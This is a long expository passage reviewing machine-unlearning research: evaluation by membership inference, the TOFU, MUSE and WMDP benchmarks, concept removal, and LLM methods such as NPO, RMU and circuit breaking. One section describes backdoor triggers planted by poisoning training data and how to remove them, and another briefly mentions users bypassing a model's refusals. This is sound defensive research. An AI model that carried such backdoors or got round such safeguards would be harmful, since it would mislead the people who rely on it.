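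Matching the reference's average accuracy isn't enough either, because two models can make equally many mistakes on different images. Since training is random, one unlearned model and one retrained model would differ somewhat even after a perfect deletion. Unlearning is defined by how the distribution of unlearned models compares with that of retrained models, so a proper test needs samples from both. The tester trains many original models with different random seeds, applies the deletion method to each, retrains many reference models, and sees whether an attacker can tell the two groups apart.

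The attacker's error rates translate into an estimate of ε. Let a be the fraction of retrained models that the attacker mistakes for unlearned ones, and b the fraction of unlearned models mistaken for retrained ones. For a chosen δ, the method's ε must be at least the larger of

> log((1 − δ − a)/b) and log((1 − δ − b)/a)

If both error rates are 10% and δ is negligible, ε is at least log 9, or about 2.2. If both are 40%, the lower bound drops to about 0.4. A low bound could mean that the deletion was good or that the attack was weak, so this kind of experiment can show that a deletion method fails but can't prove that it works.

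### Membership inference, one record at a time

Most attackers in this literature use membership inference, which works because models are usually more confident about examples they trained on. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, divide these attacks into two kinds. Population attacks apply one rule to every record, such as a single cut-off for the model's confidence, while per-example attacks build a separate rule for each record.

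The difference matters because some records are much easier to predict than others. Suppose the forget set contains an easy photograph and a hard one. Retrained models give the correct label a probability of 0.95 for the easy photograph and 0.30 for the hard one. After approximate deletion, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.40. The average is 0.625 in both cases, so comparing the averages reveals no difference. An attacker who knows what to expect for each photograph can detect both deletions.

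Hayes and colleagues' attack, U-LiRA, works as follows for one record:

1. Train many models on data that includes the record, then run the deletion method on each to remove it.
2. Train many other models without the record.
3. Note the probability p that each model gives to the record's correct label, rescale it as log(p/(1 − p)), and fit a bell curve to each group of values.
4. Compute the same value for the model under attack and see which curve makes it more likely.

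If the curve for deleted records is centred on 3 and the curve for unseen records on 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 2.8 is about 600 times more likely under the first curve. The attacker can be almost certain that the record was once in the training data.

To test the attack, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They ran each deletion method on 40 forget sets per network, each with 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Before deletion, the best population attack and U-LiRA both classified membership with more than 78% accuracy, where chance is 50%. After deletion by SCRUB, or by a method that fine-tunes while pushing weights towards zero, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over chance was two to three times that of the population attack.

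An average can hide the worst cases, even with U-LiRA. Suppose an attacker does no better than chance on 190 of 200 deleted records but always identifies the other 10. The average accuracy is (190 × 0.5 + 10 × 1)/200 = 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from perfect deletion, although deletion failed completely for 10 of the records. Hayes and colleagues found wide variation of this kind between images, and every method they tested left some forgotten images easier to identify than before the deletion.

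People in the retain set can also lose privacy. The attack did better on nearly 70% of the retained images after NegGrad+ than before, probably because such methods train further on the retain set and so fit it more closely.

Hayes and colleagues attribute the failures to records fading at different rates, so the same stopping point can be too early for one record and too late for another. They fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 they had written themselves, including random strings and invented private facts, then tried to delete the 300. When they did this by fine-tuning on the remaining data, the random strings were hardest to detect after two passes. By the tenth pass, the attack worked as well as it had before deletion, because the model now assigned the strings abnormally low probability. For the private facts and false answers, the attack's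 accuracy never fell below 80%.

They then tried to defeat their own attack by no longer applying deletion steps to a string once its probability fell to the level expected of an unseen string. Its probability often kept falling anyway, as the model learned to treat all random strings as unlikely, and the attack remained over 75% accurate.

U-LiRA isn't necessarily the strongest possible attack. It assumes that the values it measures follow bell curves, so it can give wrong results when a deletion method produces two separate clusters of values.

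### The 2023 competition

The first large public test was a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The competition ran from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. The organisers had trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. The teams had to delete about 2% of the training data, called the forget set, which contained either all of a person's pictures or none of them. They submitted code without seeing the images or knowing which attacks the organisers would use. The code had to run in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

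For each entry, the organisers produced 512 unlearned models and compared them with 512 retrained ones. For every forgotten image, they estimated a separate ε from the strongest of many simple attacks. Each image's points halved with every additional 0.5 of ε, and the forgetting score was the average across images. The organisers reduced this score if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones on the retain set or on test images.

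Most leading entries first damaged the network by resetting some layers, adding noise to weights or pushing its predictions on the forget set towards random guessing, and then trained it on the retain set to restore its accuracy. One entry removed 99% of the weights before this training. It had the best forgetting score but lost the most points for reduced accuracy.

In a later and more thorough comparison, using 1,024 models of each kind, Triantafillou and colleagues found that several entries beat the best published methods, including SCRUB. However, the teams had tuned their code for this score, unlike the inventors of the older methods. On a second dataset of handwritten characters, with little or no retuning, only some entries kept their lead.

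The comparison also discredited the field's most common measure, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set. Several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores. Triantafillou and colleagues considered scoring each method by the image it forgot least well, but many methods scored about the same, which suggests that even good entries failed to forget some images well.

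This kind of test requires retraining hundreds of models, whereas unlearning is meant to avoid retraining even one. The test is therefore worth running only if a method that passes once can be trusted on new forget sets and new data, and the results on the second dataset give limited support for that.

### Traces around the deleted example

All these tests query the model with the exact examples that were deleted. Hsu and colleagues instead altered the forgotten images by amounts too small for a person to notice. For each image, they compared how often an unlearned and a retrained model still gave the altered copies the original label:

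> residual knowledge = (share the unlearned model labels correctly) / (share the retrained model labels correctly)

If the unlearned model recognises 60 of 100 slightly altered copies of a forgotten image and the retrained model recognises 40, the ratio is 1.5, which suggests that the unlearned model retains a trace of the image. On CIFAR-10, over 7% of the forgotten images showed this residual knowledge under small alterations.

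Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement on altered inputs is "inevitable" even for certified methods. But the minimum probability of disagreement that their theorem guarantees is at most about 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), or 0.03% when ε is 1 and δ is 0.0001. The experimental result is more worrying, though it compares individual models, and two retrained models would also disagree on some altered images. Measuring the same ratio between pairs of retrained models would show how much of the 7% is ordinary variation.

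Their remedy, RURK, penalises the model during fine-tuning whenever it recognises an altered copy of a forgotten image. No retrained model is available at that stage, so the penalty applies whether or not a retrained model would recognise the copy. RURK can therefore remove too much. On CIFAR-10, the model fine-tuned with RURK misclassified 14.6% of the forget set, compared with 9.5% for the retrained reference model.

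Similar examples in the retain set cause a different problem. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built three image datasets and one question-and-answer dataset in which each target had several altered or paraphrased versions. They deleted only the target, then tried to reconstruct the image from the model or asked the model the deleted question. With most methods, much of the target's content remained in the model, and for images this was true even after retraining from scratch.

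Xu and colleagues regard this as a failure of unlearning, because the target still influences the model through related data. If the retrained reference model is the standard, the deletion succeeded but the forget set was too small.

A test can also mislead because the code doesn't do what the mathematics describes. Wu and colleagues examined a technique that other researchers had suggested could help with deletion. It slightly alters training images and labels in directions computed from influence functions. In the public code, the label changes were so small that rounding erased them. The code also calculated the image changes on cropped and rescaled copies but applied them to the originals. After Wu and colleagues corrected the image changes, the technique still failed as a deletion method in all three of their CIFAR-10 trials.

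### TOFU: invented authors and a retrained reference

For language models, retraining even one reference is usually impractical. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the training data is too large and that outside auditors often can't obtain it. Two benchmarks avoid this problem by adding the forget set during fine-tuning. The tester can then make a reference by fine-tuning the same base model without the forget set, which takes little compute.

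Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only by being fine-tuned on this data. The task is to delete what the model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them.

One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The answer in the training data is historical fiction. TOFU uses a paraphrase of that answer, since the model may have memorised the exact wording, and five false answers in the same style, such as romance. It then computes the truth ratio:

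> truth ratio = (average probability of the false answers) / (probability of the paraphrased true answer)

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. If the false answers average 0.2 and the true one scores 0.8, the ratio is 0.25, and the model clearly favours the truth. A model that had never read about Montenegro would have little reason to prefer either, so its ratio would be closer to 1.

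TOFU collects the ratios for all the forget questions from the unlearned model and from the reference, then applies the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test compares the share of each model's ratios that fall below it, and takes the largest difference. The p-value, which TOFU calls the forget quality, is the chance of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A higher forget quality is better. Because the target is the reference's distribution, a model that avoids the true answers too strongly also scores badly.

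Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods on two small language models. When they tried to delete two invented authors, no method reached a p-value of 0.05, so the test still distinguished the unlearned models from the reference. With larger forget sets, some models scored well but had become useless. One model, asked about an author's plans, produced a sentence ending in "running running running". The methods did the most damage to knowledge close to the forget set. In one run, accuracy fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts.

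The p-value depends on the number of questions, so scores for forget sets of different sizes aren't comparable. Suppose the largest difference between the two sets of ratios is 20 percentage points. With two authors (40 questions), the p-value is about 0.4, which passes easily. With 20 authors (400 questions), the same difference gives about 0.0000002. The test also doesn't match the ratios question by question, so it can miss badly deleted facts in the same way as a population attack.

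*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that forget quality also changes considerably depending on whether the tester uses the original answers or paraphrases of them.

### MUSE: why zero can be a failing score

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests deletion on real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It uses six criteria, three for the person requesting deletion and three for the developer. The person requesting deletion wants the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The developer wants the model to stay useful, handle large forget sets, and handle repeated deletion requests.

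MUSE measures the first two criteria, and usefulness on the retain set, by how far the model's output overlaps with the correct text, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for news articles:

| Model | Reproducing forgotten text | Answering questions about it | Answering questions about retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
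| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained reference model scores well above zero because a competent model can guess some of the words in a news story or an answer without having read the article. Gradient ascent gets its zeros because it leaves the model unable to answer anything. Yet MUSE treats lower scores on the first two measures as better, so the broken model beats the reference on both. Yoon and colleagues criticise this part of the benchmark for not comparing the scores with those of the retrained model.

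The privacy criterion does make that comparison. A membership attack tries to distinguish forgotten articles from articles the model never saw, and its success is summarised by a number called the AUC. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker can't tell them apart. In MUSE, values near 0 mean that the forgotten articles still look familiar to the model, and values near 1 mean that they look stranger than unseen ones. The leakage score is

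> (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the reference) / AUC of the reference

The reference's AUC on news was 0.47 and the original model's was almost 0, which gives the original a leakage score of about −100%. Most methods scored far above or far below zero. One that combined gradient ascent with training on the retain set scored +108%, because it had made the forgotten articles conspicuously strange.

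Plain gradient ascent had the best leakage score of the eight methods on news, at 5.2%. A model that has lost all its abilities responds the same way to seen and unseen articles, so its outputs give little sign of which ones it trained on. A ruined model can therefore score well on all of the first three criteria. The damage shows up in the usefulness score, which was 0.0 for gradient ascent and 55.0 for the reference.

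Results on the developer's criteria were also poor. Usefulness fell as Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens (words or fragments of words), and it also fell with each of four successive deletion requests.

Both benchmarks are easier than real deletion in one respect, because the model learned the forget set in a brief final stage of training rather than during pretraining. Later work has tended to drop their comparison with a reference. Yoon and colleagues cite several papers that use TOFU's questions without its retrained model and count a deletion as successful if the model no longer gives the right answers. A model that had only learned to refuse every question about the invented authors would pass this test.

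## Removing a concept rather than a list of examples

A developer knows which examples to delete when a person withdraws their records, but nobody can supply a complete list of examples when the concern is something a model has learned from many sources, such as how to make a nerve agent. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used the term "unlearning" for both problems, and have often judged methods built for one by the standards of the other.

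### Two reference models

They distinguish training on particular examples from learning what those examples have in common with others. The retrained reference is enough to undo the training on a forget set, but undoing the learning requires more, because the model may have learned the same thing from the remaining examples. The removal has to generalise beyond the forget set, much as learning generalises beyond the training data.

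This gives two reference models. Let D be the training data, A the training procedure, S the forget set, and S_full every training example of the concept. Then

> example deletion should match A(D ∖ S)
>
> concept removal should match A(D ∖ S_full)

If S already contains every example of the concept, the two goals are the same.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of foxes and the forget set holds ten of them. A model trained with the other 990 still recognises foxes, while a model trained without any would probably classify foxes as dogs. Example deletion aims to produce the first model. Concept removal aims to produce the second, and the method must do so using only the ten photographs in the forget set.

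If the model hasn't memorised those ten photographs, deleting them correctly leaves the model essentially unchanged. A method that made the model worse at recognising foxes would be a bad way to delete examples, though it might be a useful first step towards removing the concept.

A model trained with differential privacy is a clearer example of this. Deleting one record requires no change to the model, yet it may have fully learned the concept, because the guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it is 100 for 1,000 fox photographs, and a bound that loose rules out almost nothing.

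The usual tests can therefore be misleading. A membership inference attack might fail on all ten deleted photographs while the model still recognises every other fox. Triantafillou and colleagues also discuss work by Li and colleagues in which gradient ascent stopped a language model from producing a particular answer but shifted the probability onto paraphrases of it. That is a failure if the goal was to remove the knowledge, but it may not be if the goal was to delete one text.

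### Poisoned data, only partly found

Removing a concept differs most clearly from removing a list of examples when an attacker has poisoned the training data by planting examples to make the model misbehave. A developer who discovers this will rarely find every planted example. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this situation. They planted the poison themselves, so they knew S_full exactly and could compare both reference models.

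In one experiment, a small white pattern was added to the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and all 500 were relabelled as the same class. The trained network tended to assign any image with the pattern to that class. Each deletion method received between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images.

Retraining from scratch without the discovered images deletes those examples perfectly, but it did not weaken the attack when fewer than 80% of the poisoned images had been discovered. The hundred or more that remained were enough for the network to learn the poisoned behavior again. SCRUB and ordinary fine-tuning also did poorly, since both train on a retain set that still contains poison.

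Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the rest of the data, did much better. It removed the effect of the poison with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. But it also lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

It failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They suspected that a few weights link the white pattern to the wrong class, whereas confusion between cats and dogs is spread across the network. Consistent with this, some weights were around 800 times as important to the poisoned images as to the retain set, but the ratio never reached 200 for the swapped labels.

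Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain such differences by how regular the corruption is. A trigger pattern is regular, so a network can learn it from a few examples and apply it to new images. Random labelling errors share no pattern, so any that remain affect only the model's predictions on those same examples. Leftover examples therefore do the most damage when the corruption is regular.

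Their method accepts that training on the retain set will bring some corruption back, and tries to control where it goes:

1. Add new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. Push the original part of the network away from its answers on the discovered examples, which also damages its general accuracy.
3. Train on the whole dataset to repair that damage, sending all the discovered examples through one shared path in the new neurons, so that the network learns the corruption there.
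4. Delete the new neurons.

Schoepf and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates. On average, the network gave the correct label to 81% of the corrupted inputs, compared with 54% after retraining without the discovered examples and 35% with no intervention. Accuracy on clean test images was about 90% in all three cases.

Methods that edit selected weights remain fragile. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) tested Potion, a successor to synaptic dampening, on CIFAR-10. When 2% of the training data was poisoned, Potion cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 2.3% with almost no loss of accuracy, but when 10% was poisoned, accuracy fell to 18.2%.

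Goel and colleagues point to results in learning theory suggesting that it may be impossible to use the discovered poison to find the rest when the known sample is small and the manipulation is hard to see. It can work in easier conditions. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes tracing poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data of text-summarisation models by their influence, then applying gradient ascent to them. Of the examples flagged, 92.6% were poisoned, and the models recovered 85.3% of their normal behaviour. The first figure, the precision, doesn't measure how many poisoned examples were missed, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the missed ones can matter a great deal.

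### Skills learned from forbidden data

Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for making a model match one retrained without a precisely specified forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". They would give everything else, including stopping a model from giving harmful answers, names such as "suppression", "editing" or "alignment".

Their reason is that these other goals depend on a policy, which cannot be determined from the training data. If a model should forget how to make bombs, somebody has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also much of the relevant chemistry. A request to forget Stephen King might mean forgetting his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

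Deleting a fixed list of examples can require far more than stopping the model from revealing them. Yoon and colleagues define a derived capability as an ability that the model plausibly gained from the forget set and can use beyond those examples. For instance, a model may gain general skill at mathematics from unauthorised worked solutions, such as reasoning written by another company's model.

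A model can refuse the original questions and still keep that skill, so the proper test of deletion uses new kinds of mathematical problem and compares the model's results with those of a model that was never trained on the solutions. The unlearned model shouldn't be able to solve problems that this reference model can't. But if the reference model can solve them because it learned the skill from permitted data, removing the skill would be a mistake.

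This requirement is uncomfortable for developers because the forbidden data may have improved the product. A method that preserves that improvement could be useful, but Yoon and colleagues would not call it unlearning.

Poison is also a derived capability, and it shows a limit of their definition. If the forget set contains only the discovered half of the poison, the retrained reference model still responds to the trigger, and a model that matches it counts as a success. A developer who wants to remove the response to the trigger needs the second reference model, trained without any of the poison, as the target. This target is well defined and requires very few policy decisions, since each image either was tampered with or wasn't.

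Yoon and colleagues have a stronger case with bomb-making. But the policy question there is which examples belong to the concept. Once someone has answered it, unlearning again has a reference model, the one that training without those examples would have produced. The two papers differ less than their terminology suggests, and a claim about unlearning is clear enough if it specifies its reference model. Yoon and colleagues accept keeping "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers as a reasonable compromise, provided that each qualifier comes with a guarantee and a baseline.

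### Objections to the idea of a concept

In practice, nobody can list S_full for a concept like virology in a dataset of trillions of words. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their definition as a conceptual one. They add that researchers who work with other people's language models often can't see the training data, so their forget set may contain no training examples. For such models, the second reference defines success but doesn't provide a way to measure it. Experimenters can measure it when they have planted the concept themselves, as with poison, though it's uncertain how well results on white patterns apply to virology.

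A sample also doesn't determine where the concept ends. Ten descriptions of nerve agents are examples of nerve-agent synthesis, of organophosphorus chemistry, and of chemistry. A method that generalises from them may remove more or less than its user intended. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a reported "ripple effect", in which a language model made to forget the steps for theft may also forget the steps for making a bomb. That would be welcome if the target was harmful advice in general, but it also shows removal spreading to subjects that nobody listed.

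Some abilities don't come from a separable set of data. Almost any photograph helps an image model learn to detect edges, so there is no sensible subset to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such skills from their definition. This could matter for dangerous knowledge, some of which may depend on general reasoning or ordinary science.

Another objection is that the field already has suitable labels, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that these labels don't distinguish what a method is given from what it achieves. Every method is given some data, and deleting that data may change nothing, remove knowledge of one example, or remove a whole concept, depending on the data's influence. It is unclear which of these outcomes "data unlearning" covers. The reply is fair, but it supports defining the labels rather than replacing them.

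### How much of a domain has to go

Even when a developer has collected all the unwanted examples, removing every one might take too much computation or cost too much useful data. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, ask how few deletions would be enough. They treat the unwanted domain and the wanted one as probability distributions, p₁ and p₂, and look for an edited dataset with distribution p such that

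> KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much worse p predicts data from a domain than that domain's own distribution does. A large α means the edited data represents the unwanted domain poorly, and a small ε means it still represents the wanted domain well. This ε is unrelated to the one in certified unlearning.

For two bell curves of equal width, write K for KL(p₁ ‖ p₂). The smallest ε possible for a given α of at least K is

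> ε = (√α − √K)²

If K is 2, dropping the unwanted domain leaves p equal to p₂, so α is 2 and ε is 0. Increasing α to 8 raises ε to 2, which damages the wanted domain. Setting α above K makes the data less like the unwanted domain than data that never contained it. Gradient ascent has a similar problem when it raises the error on a forget set far above the retrained reference's.

Some examples matter more than others, so Allouah and colleagues delete those that look most typical of the unwanted domain and least like the wanted one, then retrain. To halve a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10's cats, they had to delete 80% of the cat photographs when choosing at random, but 50% when using the best selection rule. To lower a spam filter's detection rate to 60%, they had to delete 90% of the spam messages at random, or 70% by selection.

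Choosing which examples to remove helped less with a classifier of toxic comments. Its detection rate on profane comments stayed near 88% until about 80% of them had been removed, whichever selection rule Allouah and colleagues used. In all of these experiments, the model became much worse at the domain only after at least half of the domain's examples were removed, and even then it kept some of its ability.

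Later work relies less on bell curves to select what to delete. Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, train a classifier to tell unwanted passages from wanted ones using a language model's internal representations of the text. They then delete the passages the classifier rates most likely to be unwanted. They prove that with perfect estimates this ranking gives the greatest removal and the least damage for any fixed number of deletions. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the divergence with a statistical test of how easily someone could tell the edited data from each domain. They show that both random and selective deletion fall short of what is theoretically possible.

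The methods in all three papers start with samples already sorted into unwanted and wanted, so they don't solve the problem of undiscovered poison. For a regular trigger, leaving part of the domain in place would be dangerous, since Goel and colleagues found that a fifth of the poison could keep the attack working.

### When removal misses its purpose

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a developer who manages to retrain a model without any of the listed examples may not achieve what the law or the public wanted. The paper distinguishes removing data's influence on a model from output suppression, which stops the model or the system around it from expressing something, and neither can substitute for the other.

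The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so it already resembles a model retrained without the unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him, because its training images include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. If those were removed too, someone would still have to decide whether to remove other cartoon mice. Courts judge whether a picture is "substantially similar" to a protected one, and no deletion algorithm can make that judgement in advance.

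Suppressing a concept with a filter leaves knowledge of it in the system as a whole, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman. The filter may also block lawful parody. If a statute requires the deletion of particular training data, a filter probably won't satisfy it, however well it blocks the concept.

In privacy cases, the right remedy depends on the complaint. Removal may satisfy someone who objects that a company used their records without consent, even if the model can still make guesses about them. It may not be enough for someone who fears exposure, because a model retrained without a patient's records could still infer their illness from the records of similar patients and a few details in the prompt.

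The boundaries of what to remove are least certain when the goal is safety. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, so removing everything that could contribute would remove ordinary chemistry. A user can also restore removed knowledge by pasting it into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it. An answer that is harmless by itself may also give someone with other sources the last piece of information they need. Bogen and colleagues want researchers to test each method against the law or policy it is meant to serve, and they advise regulators to judge whether a developer took reasonable steps rather than expect perfect results.

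## How language models are made to forget

Nearly all the methods in this section fine-tune a trained language model, whether to delete examples or to remove concepts. They differ mainly in what they train the model to do on the forget set.

### The common objective

In their survey of unlearning for language models, Xu and colleagues write the quantity that most methods minimise as a weighted sum:

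> J = λ₁ × (forgetting loss) + λ₂ × (retention loss) + λ₃ × (distance from the original model)

The forgetting loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, by some chosen measure, and the retention loss is low when it still does well on the retain set. An optional last term penalises any large change to the model.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes two common retention losses: the ordinary training error on the retain set, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's. The full retain set is enormous, so in practice developers use a small sample or a stand-in such as Wikipedia articles. The retention loss therefore protects only knowledge that resembles that data.

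Forgetting and retention often pull the weights in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe a remedy by Bu and colleagues, which scales the two pulls to equal strength. If g_r and g_f are the gradients of the ordinary error on the retain set and the forget set, each step moves the weights against

> g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_f/‖g_f‖

A small enough step in this direction lowers the error on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. But if the two gradients point the same way, their difference is zero and the weights don't move, so the method can't separate the two sets.

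### Gradient ascent, and why it ruins the model

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace gradient ascent on language models to a 2023 paper by Jang and colleagues. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The forgetting loss is

> L = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

Minimising the loss makes the model assign lower probability to the texts in the forget set. The loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

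Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use a simple classifier to show why gradient ascent is so destructive. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, training pushes that answer's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Ordinary training raises p, so the push fades as the model learns the answer. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the push but keeps the same factor. That factor is only 0.01 when p is 0.99, but it rises to almost 1 as p nears zero and stays there, so the method pushes hardest on answers the model has already lost.

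Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. A language model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so this drift soon makes its writing on unrelated subjects worse too.

They saw this on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. When they deleted two of the 200 authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth step and then got much worse. Adding a retention loss, which turns the method into NegGrad+ (called gradient difference in language-model papers), did not prevent the decline. The best step to stop at varied between cases with no clear pattern.

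### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method for training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO has only rejected answers, namely those in the forget set. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

> L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

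where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each answer:

> W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 0.1, the weight changes as follows:

| Answer's probability compared with the original model | NPO weight | Gradient ascent weight |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 times lower | 0.77 | 1 |
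| 10 billion times lower | 0.18 | 1 |

In the middle row, for example, r is 0.01 and r^0.1 is about 0.63, so W is about 1.26/1.63, or 0.77. The last row is less extreme than it looks, because r is a product over tokens. For a 20-token answer, r reaches one ten-billionth when each token becomes about a third as likely.

Unlike gradient ascent, NPO thus pushes the model less as an answer becomes unlikely. A larger β makes this push fade sooner, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In the logistic regression setting, the weights' distance from their starting point keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is far slower than under gradient ascent.

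On TOFU, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, NPO with a retention loss was the only method that passed the benchmark's comparison with the retrained reference after making the model forget 20 authors, while keeping the model useful. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weight of the retention loss, the method also passed when the model had to forget half of the authors, and even 90% of them.

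Raising the weight of the retention loss from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting score and usefulness, but raising it to 5 lowered the forgetting score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retention loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts. This would make the unlearned model more like the retrained reference, which also writes fluent sentences with wrong facts.

A later variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and uses the average log-probability per token, so an answer's length matters less.

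### Refusals and substitute answers

A developer can also train the model to say something else. Each prompt x in the forget set gets a new answer ỹ, and the forgetting loss is the ordinary training error on it:

> L = −average of log π(ỹ | x)

The new answer may be "I don't know" or a plausible falsehood. Because this is ordinary training, it doesn't diverge as gradient ascent does, but the model can start refusing other questions too. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also said "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

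Eldan and Russinovich used substitute text in 2023 to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. As Lizzo and Heck describe it, they compared a baseline model with one that had extra training on the books to find the words most closely tied to them. They then replaced those words with generic ones and fine-tuned the model on the resulting predictions.

Ren and colleagues classify both approaches as suppression rather than removal.

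### Redirecting the model's internal activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which corrupts these numbers on the forget set. The loss is

> L = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget-set tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain-set tokens

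Here h(t) is token t's activation at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is its activation in the original model. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, fixed before training, and the number c sets how far along u the activations should go. The second term is the retention loss, weighted by α. Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

Researchers found that large activations in an early layer are hard for later layers to process. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) explains that the randomised activations make the model's scores for possible next tokens more random, so its answers have low confidence and are often wrong or nonsensical.

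*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) splits RMU's forgetting loss into two parts: the distance between the average activation and c·u, and the spread of the activations around their average. The loss reaches zero only if every forget-set token has the same activation, in which case the later layers could not distinguish one fact from another.

Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also reroutes activations, but doesn't fix where they should go. On harmful text, its loss is

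> L = average of max(0, cos(h(t), h₀(t)))

The cosine between the new and original activations is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At that point the loss is zero and training stops pushing them apart. A retention loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. The method is meant to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it, even if a user has bypassed the model's refusals. This is output suppression because the method has no list of training examples to delete and doesn't try to imitate a model trained without them.

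### WMDP and RMU's first results

Li and colleagues built a benchmark along with the method. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first release had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668.

The test is a proxy because a public test of dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled content. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since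 the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

RMU's forget set contained biology papers and cybersecurity documents from GitHub, and its retain set contained Wikipedia text. RMU didn't train on the questions, so they test whether it removed the underlying concepts. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, in percent except for the last column. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench rates conversation.

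| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

RMU brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered the MMLU score by only one point. The two methods borrowed from image classification removed less knowledge and did much more harm to general performance. Results were similar on two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral. All three models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, and these figures matter mostly because researchers compare later methods with RMU.

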